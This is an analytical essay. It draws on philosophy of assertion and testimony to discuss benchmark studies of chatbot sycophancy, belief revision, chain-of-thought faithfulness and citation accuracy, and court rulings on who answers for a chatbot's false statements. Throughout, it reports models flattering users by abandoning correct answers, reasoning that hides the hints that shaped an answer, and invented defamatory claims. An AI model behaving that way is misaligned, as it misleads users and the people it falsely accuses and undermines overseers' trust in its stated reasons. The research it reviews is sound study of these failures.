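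The simplest of the four kinds of rebuttal only contradicted the model's answer. The others added a claim to expertise, then a justification, and finally an invented citation. A model that changed its answer because of the citation was responding to something that looked like evidence. *FIGS* (2026) also objects that the overall rate counts a model as sycophantic both when it gives in to pressure and when it corrects a mistake after a valid challenge.

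On Brandom's account, a speaker should answer even a bare contradiction, since Carla's "No, it's open" was enough to oblige Ana to give a reason. The best response to a user who denies a true statement is therefore to defend it with a reason. A model that only repeats its verdict keeps its claim, as Ana did, but doesn't give a reason for it. Scores based on the final verdict can't distinguish a model that defends its claim from one that only repeats it.

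### Newer models and the cost of stubbornness

Some models tested in 2026 still gave way often. Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026), in *TrussTutor-Bench*, tested thirteen models on 200 problems about the forces in trusses. They gave each model a correct solution from an imaginary student who insisted that the solution was wrong. On problems the models had solved by themselves, they rejected the student's correct work in 1.6% to 50.0% of cases, depending on the model. The best models almost never gave way, so not all language models have this weakness.

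The student said that her friends, her professor and the answer key all disagreed with her. This would normally be good evidence of a mistake, but the model could check the calculation. Apostolakis and colleagues didn't also ask the model about the same correct work in neutral words, so they can't tell how much of the failure came from the pressure rather than from a general tendency to find fault.

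Weaker challenges change fewer answers. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, depending on the model, while asserting something false changed 15% to 34%. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges with no content can make models give up right answers but don't lead them to correct wrong ones. The models in *SycEval* corrected many wrong answers, probably because the rebuttals gave them more information.

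Even models that are good at a subject can be swayed by a user. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), some of the most accurate models, such as DeepSeek V3.2, did much worse when the user offered a wrong justification that another model had produced. Gemini 3 Flash held up best.

One explanation for sycophancy is that people who rate replies prefer those that agree with them, so training on their ratings teaches models to give in. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They adapted the *SycEval* procedure with different questions and new rebuttals, so their figures aren't comparable with those in *SycEval*. The table shows how often each model changed a right answer to a wrong one.

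| Model | After pre-training | After training on example answers | After training on preferences | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

All three models gave in on factual questions most often before they were trained to be helpful, and preference training made only one of them give in more often. By contrast, agreement with a user's opinions about politics or philosophy rose from about 72% after pre-training to over 91% in the final versions, and most of the increase came from training on example answers. Giving in on facts and agreeing with opinions may therefore have different causes.

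Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, suggest that a model that gives way to a user on a factual question is giving too much weight to the user's word as evidence. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions with a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed experts and reference works more often than the user, and followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference, which is hard to explain if the model was trying to please the user.

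This resembles how people treat testimony. On Burge's view, a hearer may accept what she is told unless she has stronger reasons against it. The models had such reasons, since they could answer the questions correctly when the false claim was left out. If Shapira and colleagues are right, the models went wrong by giving one person's unsupported word too much weight against what they could otherwise work out.

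But a model that resists users may also resist evidence. In another comparison, half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had first got wrong. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was therefore much harder than Sonnet 5 to mislead or correct. Instructions not to defer to the user lowered the adoption rates for both users and credible sources. In open models, disabling a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also weakened the response to reliable sources.

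A fair test therefore needs two rates, which *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines separately. The first, which should be low, is how often a model abandons a right answer when the user pushes back without new information. The second, which should be high, is how often it corrects a wrong answer when given relevant evidence. A model that never changes its mind will score well on a benchmark that reports only the first rate.

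### Withdrawing a conclusion when the evidence changes

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, tested about 30 models on conclusions that new information might undermine. Their dataset, Belief-R, uses a task that the psychologist Ruth Byrne introduced in 1989. Suppose that if a student has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has one. The model should conclude that she will study late. It then receives one of two further premises:

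- **Update.** If the library stays open, she will study late there. This is a reminder that the library might close, so the model should now conclude that she may or may not study late.
- **Maintain.** If she has textbooks to read, she will study late there. This only adds another reason for going, so the model should keep its conclusion.

The dataset has 1,074 items of the first kind and 670 of the second. Wilie and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on the two kinds, and the best models, which included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 models, scored only about 50%. A model would also average 50% if it never changed its conclusion, scoring 0% on the first kind and 100% on the second, or if it always answered "may or may not". Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, and asking them to reason step by step hardly helped.

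However, the questions ask what *necessarily* follows if the premises are true. In standard logic, a conclusion that follows from two premises still follows after adding a third, so the student will study late in both cases. Wilie and colleagues took their correct answers from human annotators and kept only items on which at least four out of five agreed. People read the premise about the library as a condition that has to be met, much as Ben treats the news that a sign is stuck as undermining an inference from what the sign shows. Brandom would side with the annotators, but a model that kept its conclusion may have followed the literal meaning of "necessarily".

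Later tests suggest that at least some models still have this difficulty. *DERELAB* (2026) found a significant bias towards the earlier conclusion in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Several models often classified new evidence as weakening a conclusion, yet in the same reply classified the conclusion as still following. That can be correct, because weaker support can still be enough, but when it isn't, the model has described the problem correctly without acting on it.

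Smaller models fail in more basic ways. When *DeltaLogic* (2026) changed one premise of a reasoning problem, some small models kept the outdated conclusion and others became unsure of everything. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) gave seven models evidence in steps and compared them with an ideal reasoner who updates by the rules of probability. Larger models were better at inferring a hidden fact from the evidence, but they didn't reliably use it to predict what would happen next. On Brandom's account, anyone who commits to a claim also commits to its consequences, so a model that revises a claim and then reasons as if it hadn't has only partly withdrawn it.

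These failures matter to reliabilists too, since a system that can't respond to evidence against its answers will keep the false ones.

### One Claude answer under two challenges

Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied Brandom's scorekeeping to one conversation with Claude Sonnet in November 2025. He asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude replied that adults should generally be free to choose, and that such companions can comfort lonely people but also carry risks such as dependency. It concluded that regulation was better than a ban.

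Muhammad then challenged the answer, first by asking Claude to reconsider it using harsher terms, such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude accepted that the concerns were serious but kept its conclusion, comparing AI companions with social media and dating apps, which governments regulate rather than ban. He objects that if companies are exploiting lonely people, the appeal to free choice no longer supports the conclusion in the same way, and that Claude never explained why exploitation calls only for regulation.

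Next he told Claude to suppose long-term studies showed that AI companions made users more withdrawn and harmed their mental health. Claude admitted that this would contradict the benefits it had described, and said a ban would become more defensible if the harm was severe and widespread. But it never said that its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how a reasonable speaker would revise her view without fully revising its own.

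The first challenge gives him a better case than the second. The studies were imaginary, so "If that is what the data show, a ban is easier to defend" was a sensible reply. A person who gave it would have accepted a conditional claim and kept her view until she saw the data. *AssertBench* penalises models for changing a verdict because a user says something without evidence, and it would be odd to penalise Claude for keeping its verdict here. A fairer test would give the model a real study that contradicts its answer.

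One conversation also can't show what Claude usually does. A chatbot's replies vary by chance, so the same prompts might have produced a plain retraction another time. Muhammad acknowledges that his test is narrow and that many people would hedge in the same way. He answers that a person belongs to a practice in which others can later hold her to what she said. That may be right, but it concerns her standing among other people, and the transcript provides no evidence for it.

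### Citing a source and relying on it

If the driver asks how the chatbot knows that the bridge is closed, it may cite the county's traffic page, and she can check whether the page supports the answer. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people make this check for four search engines that wrote cited answers, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they came with. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, found that about 30% of the individual statements GPT-4o made with web search were unsupported by the sources it cited. Developers have since replaced the products tested in both studies, so the rates may be different now.

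Even a supporting citation might have nothing to do with why the chatbot gave its answer. The chatbot could have produced "The bridge is closed" from old text and then found a page that supported it. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the **basing relation**. Ingrid based her belief about the neighbourhood on a black cat, even though she had crime reports that supported it.

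On the usual view, a belief is based on a reason only if the reason helps to cause or sustain it. Keith Lehrer disputed this in 1971 with the example of a lawyer who becomes convinced by tarot cards that his client is innocent. The cards lead him to look at the evidence again, and he finds a complicated but conclusive proof. Because the case is so emotional, only his faith in the cards lets him believe that the client is innocent. Lehrer held that the lawyer knows this because he understands the proof. Many philosophers disagree, since the lawyer would still believe in his client's innocence if the proof were bad.

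To test whether a model bases its answer on the reasons it gives, researchers can change something that might influence the answer and check whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern.

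Newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer do better, but still not well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints into questions, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

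Written reasoning can still affect a model's answer, because the model continues whatever text is already there, including its own earlier steps. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answer often changed on some tasks and hardly ever on others. So the driver can't tell from reading an explanation whether it describes what produced the answer.

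Whether the evidence led to the answer or was found afterward matters a great deal to Goldman. It may matter less to Brandom, whose scorekeepers can count Ana as entitled to her claim because of a sign she noticed only after guessing. Similarly, a chatbot may find a good source only after printing its answer. Testers could alter the traffic page and ask the question again. If the chatbot kept its answer, it probably never relied on the page.

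### Matching the wording to the support

Speakers can also mislead people by sounding more certain than they have a right to be. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, tried to measure this in 225 argumentative texts: 75 by experts, 75 by non-experts, and 75 by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He counted rhetorical devices, such as groups of three parallel phrases, and two kinds of cautious wording. *Genuine* markers, such as "may" or "some studies suggest", limit a claim or indicate its evidence. *Performed hesitancy*, such as calling a question complex, sounds uncertain but does neither.

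His main score combines them, with all counts taken per sentence:

divergence = (rhetorical devices × performed hesitancy) ÷ (genuine markers + 1).

The table gives the average counts and scores. Its fourth column, which Bakhshi doesn't report, divides the second column by the third.

| Writers | Genuine markers per sentence | Performed hesitancy per sentence | Genuine ÷ performed | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
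| Experts | 0.283 | 0.057 | 5.0 | 0.009 |
| Non-experts | 0.182 | 0.058 | 3.1 | 0.012 |
| Language models | 0.242 | 0.114 | 2.1 | 0.017 |

The four models used about twice as much performed hesitancy as either group of people, with no significant difference between the models. They also used groups of three nearly twice as often as experts did, 7.13 times per text against 3.73.

Bakhshi also reports a ratio of genuine to performed markers, but he adds 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The counts are so much smaller than 1 that his ratio nearly equals the number of genuine markers. It therefore places the models above the non-experts, while the simple division in the table places them below.

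A more serious problem is that the divergence score gives zero to any text with no performed hesitancy, even one that flatly declares that sleep loss destroys the brain, so it misses the plainest kind of overclaiming. The score also depends only on wording, so it can't show whether a claim had evidence behind it. A model annotated the texts, without a formal check against human coders, and the prompts had told the tested models to engage honestly with uncertainty. The study is good evidence that these models have a recognisable style, but much weaker evidence that they claim more than they are entitled to.

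### Reporting a belief without sharing it

To keep score, Ben has to be able to say that Carla thinks the bridge is open without claiming that it is. Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tested something close to this in 24 models, using KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In one task, the user states a belief and asks whether she holds it. If she writes that she believes the bridge is open and then asks whether she believes it, the correct answer is yes, even if the bridge is closed.

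When asked whether a user held a belief she had stated, GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time if the belief was true but only 64.4% if it was false. DeepSeek-R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The newer models in the study were right about other people's false beliefs 95% of the time, but about the user's own only 62.6% of the time. So they could distinguish a belief from a fact, but did so less reliably when the user was speaking about herself. Perhaps training to correct users' mistakes led them to answer whether the belief was true instead of whether the user held it.

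The mistake is the reverse of sycophancy, since the model contradicts the user about something she is better placed to know. In Brandom's terms, it confuses attributing a commitment with endorsing it. Suzgun and colleagues also found that most models lacked a firm grasp of the rule that a person can know only what is true. Models released since the study may do better, so GPT-4o's failures don't show how a 2026 model would answer.

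### Whether passing would be enough

Suppose a new chatbot passed all these tests. It would defend true answers, correct false ones when given evidence, cite the sources it had used and keep its users' beliefs apart from its own. A reliabilist would want to know how much more often its answers were true. She could then trust it on the subjects the tests covered without asking whether it did more than conform to the norms of claiming.

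Sambrotta would deny that conforming to those norms amounts to following them, and Fenoglio would say that the chatbot still had no standing among the people it talked to. Better scores wouldn't change either view, because neither rests on how often models fail. Brandom's own requirement, that a speaker keep track of commitments and entitlements, is easier to connect with evidence because the tests measure some of the behaviour this would produce.

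These tests rarely follow a claim long enough to show whether a model that withdraws it also stops relying on what it inferred from it. Suppose the chatbot tells the driver that the bridge is closed and that the number 12 bus is therefore taking the longer route. She replies that cars are crossing the bridge, and the chatbot apologises. Half an hour later she asks when the bus will arrive. If the chatbot still adds ten minutes for the detour, it has withdrawn the sentence but is still relying on its consequences. If it gives the normal time and explains why, it has done what Ana would have to do, and anyone who denies that it is keeping score would have to point to a difference between it and Ana that lies outside the conversation.

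## Court rulings since 2024 on who answers for a chatbot's statement

If the driver loses money because of a chatbot's false reply, she can sue, and a court will have to decide who is responsible for the reply even if philosophers disagree about whether chatbots make claims. Courts in Canada, the United States and Germany have ruled on false or disputed AI output since 2024. The courts disagree about when a company counts as having made a statement that its system produced, but none of the rulings below holds the system itself responsible.

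### An airline and its refund rules

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date, but it linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a partial refund. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay.

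*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on that statement. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot.

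The link to the correct page didn't help the airline. Rivers saw no reason why Moffatt should have known which part of the website to trust, or why customers should have to check one part against another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88, which left him paying what the flights would have cost if the chatbot's reply had been true. In Brandom's terms, the airline had made two incompatible claims, and the tribunal held, in effect, that it couldn't avoid responsibility for one by pointing to the other.

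Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautions that the decision is low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada didn't explain how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. The airline also relied on contract terms that it never showed the tribunal, so the ruling leaves open whether better evidence of such terms would have protected it.

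### A reader who did not believe the reply

In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open his link. After more attempts, it stated that the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, for defamation.

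Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. She found that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could not have taken the reply to communicate "actual facts", as the legal scholar Eric Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. The version of ChatGPT Riehl used had a cutoff date before the lawsuit began, and it had repeatedly shown him warnings that it could be wrong. OpenAI's terms, quoted by the American Enterprise Institute, required users to "evaluate Output for accuracy". Riehl admitted that he hadn't believed the reply, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

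Cason also found that Walters hadn't proved fault. OpenAI had taken reasonable care to reduce such errors, so it wasn't negligent. And it hadn't acted with "actual malice", which in American libel law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular reply would probably be false.

ChatGPT's sentence could still be a claim despite the first finding. Riehl's position shows only that he wasn't entitled to believe the reply. If a notorious liar tells Ben that Carla stole money, the liar has accused Carla even if Ben doesn't believe it. A warning can turn a sentence into something other than a claim, as the word "novel" on a book's cover does, but people use ChatGPT to find things out, and OpenAI warned that its replies might be false, not that they were fiction.

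### German courts on Google's AI answers

Google often shows a summary written by a language model, called an AI Overview, above its search results. In January 2026 two Munich publishers found that searching for their business with the German word for "scam", which Google's software suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes". It linked them to firms they had no connection with and stated that they trapped customers in subscriptions. One of its sources, a law firm's warning about another business, didn't mention the publishers.

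On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of these claims (LG München I, 2026). The publishers had to show that the overview was Google's own statement rather than just other people's content that Google had helped users find. Under German law, a company adopts content as its own if a reasonable average user would think the company had taken responsibility for it. The publishers didn't have to prove that Google was at fault.

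The court held that the overview was Google's own statement because it evaluated the search results in new words, arranged them under its own headings and added advice. Above all, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google alone controlled the system and could have checked the overview against those pages. If Google were not responsible for the invented claims, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, since no website had made those claims.

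Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker can be liable for a mistake even if the audience could have discovered it. A newspaper is responsible for a headline that readers can understand by itself, even if they could read the article inside. The overview gave no hint that it might be unreliable, and it would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

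The court also divided the burden of giving reasons in a way that resembles Brandom's default and challenge. Google had to provide evidence that claims were true if they could seriously damage the publishers' reputation, and complaints by unknown customers on review sites weren't enough. The court thought the overview's claim that the publishers worked with a certain debt collector was less damaging, so the publishers had to show that it was false. They didn't, and the court refused to ban it. Unlike Brandom's scorekeepers, the court considered how much harm each claim would do.

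The court also held Google responsible for fewer implications of its statements than a speaker would be in Brandom's model. The publishers wanted to stop Google from claiming that they sold subscriptions dishonestly, but the overview hadn't explicitly said so, and readers might have reached that opinion themselves. The court held that a speaker is responsible for an implied claim only if it is a claim of fact and readers can hardly avoid inferring it.

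By the time of the hearing, new overviews warned users not to confuse the publishers with the dubious business, a change that a tester might count as a successful correction. The court still saw a danger that the old claims would return, because Google couldn't rule that out and hadn't given a binding promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat them. Only Google could make that promise, regardless of its system's later output.

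Google announced an appeal and then settled, according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, so no higher court has reviewed the judgment. On 24 September 2026 a court in Aachen applied the judgment's reasoning to AI Mode, a part of Google's search that writes longer answers. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that AI Mode attributed another professor's suspension and criminal conviction to a doctor. Google had refused to act when the doctor complained. The court issued its order without hearing Google, which can still challenge it.

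A Hamburg court had been more lenient in September 2025, according to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026). The court attributed an AI overview containing invented customer complaints to Google, but held that Google had to act only once the affected business had shown that the claim was false. That same month, a Frankfurt court refused to act against an AI overview about surgery because it found the text "ultimately not false" when read as a whole, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*.

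A Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion in June 2026. A perfume company had complained that Google's overviews named its brands beside links to cheap imitations. The court treated the overviews as a new format for search results, not as Google's own statements, and found no trademark infringement. Search Engine Journal points out that the Berlin overview accurately repeated what other websites said, while those in Munich and Aachen invented connections. This difference would matter in conversation too. If someone challenges a claim that Ana attributes to Carla, Ana can refer them to Carla only if Carla made it.

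### What a warning can do

The table compares the three rulings that deal most fully with warnings and reliance.

| | Moffatt | Walters | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who made the statement?** | The airline | Nobody had stated a fact to this reader | Google |
| **Did the company have to be at fault?** | Yes, and it was careless | Yes, and the judge found no fault | No |
| **Effect of warnings or links** | The link was no defence | The warnings helped to defeat the claim | The links were no defence |
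| **Could the reader rely on it?** | Yes | No | Yes, users normally had no reason to check |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because ChatGPT gave Riehl explicit warnings and he had other reasons for doubt, while the Munich overview contained no warning. The Munich judgment therefore doesn't show what effect a prominent warning would have had. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts that English courts will follow the approach in Moffatt, but lists the effect of disclaimers as an open question.

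It also matters whether the person complaining read the false statement, as Moffatt did, or was its subject, as Walters and the publishers were. A warning may remove a reader's entitlement to believe the reply, but the publishers never agreed to Google's terms, and they lose a customer whenever someone ignores the warning. Walters avoided this kind of harm because the only reader in his case did not believe the statement.

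A warning that applies to every reply also doesn't help anyone find the false ones. The driver would learn more from a note that the chatbot had found no traffic notice from today. Such a note would limit what the operator was claiming about the bridge, whereas with a general warning the operator leaves the claim unqualified and asks her not to rely on it.

In July 2026, Google failed to get a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck dismissed, though the court hasn't decided who is right (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines Starbuck's theory for proving actual malice, under which a chatbot allegedly "rats out its maker". If Starbuck wants to use the chatbot's output as evidence of what Google knew, he will need to explain why that output is reliable when he says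 its output about him was not.

In the other case, the reader says he did rely on a chatbot. Klaus Elmfelt, a Danish tenant, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in early November 2026. According to Proto Thema's *ChatGPT*, he alleges that ChatGPT assured him he could legally withhold his rent without risking eviction, and that he lost his home after three months without paying. No court has ruled on his allegations. If OpenAI cites its warnings in its defense, a judge may have to decide whether they protect the company when a user, unlike Riehl, believed what he read.

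### Answering for words nobody believed

Nobody at Google seems to have believed that the publishers ran a scam, or to have considered the question before the publishers complained. The Munich court classified some of the overview's sentences as opinions, but said that they came from an algorithm and didn't express any person's conviction. This counted against Google because, the court reasoned, freedom of expression mainly protected people who wanted to state their views, while Google was chiefly running a business. Google also failed to show that it or its system had checked the claims.

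These rulings are hard to explain if asserting something means expressing a belief, because the company's "statement" must then be a legal fiction. Commitment theories fit them better. Under the German test for adopting content, for example, a company can take on a claim without meaning to. Sparrow and Flenady look for someone who *accepts* responsibility for a machine's output, but Air Canada and Google both denied responsibility and the courts imposed it on them anyway, so a reader can have someone to hold to account even when nobody accepts that role.

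The courts based their rulings on who controlled the system, who could have checked its output and who would otherwise have had no remedy. None of these reasons depends on whether the system understood anything. Rivers would have reached the same result if the false refund rule had appeared on a static web page, which makes no claims of its own. The rulings fit the idea of proxy assertion, in which the company speaks through the machine and bears any penalty.

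The rulings also don't show that chatbots can't assert things. An employer may have to pay for an employee's careless statement even though the employee made it. Courts usually look for someone who can pay damages or obey an order, so they would have the same reason to hold the company responsible even if its chatbot met every condition that Brandom or Butlin and Viebahn set for assertion.

The rulings are even less informative about knowledge. German law generally permits true factual claims about people, however damaging. If the connection the overview invented between the publishers and the dubious business had happened to be real, Google would probably have been free to publish it, even though the system would have had no better evidence and no more reliable a method. Sellars and Goldman would both deny that such a lucky invention was knowledge.
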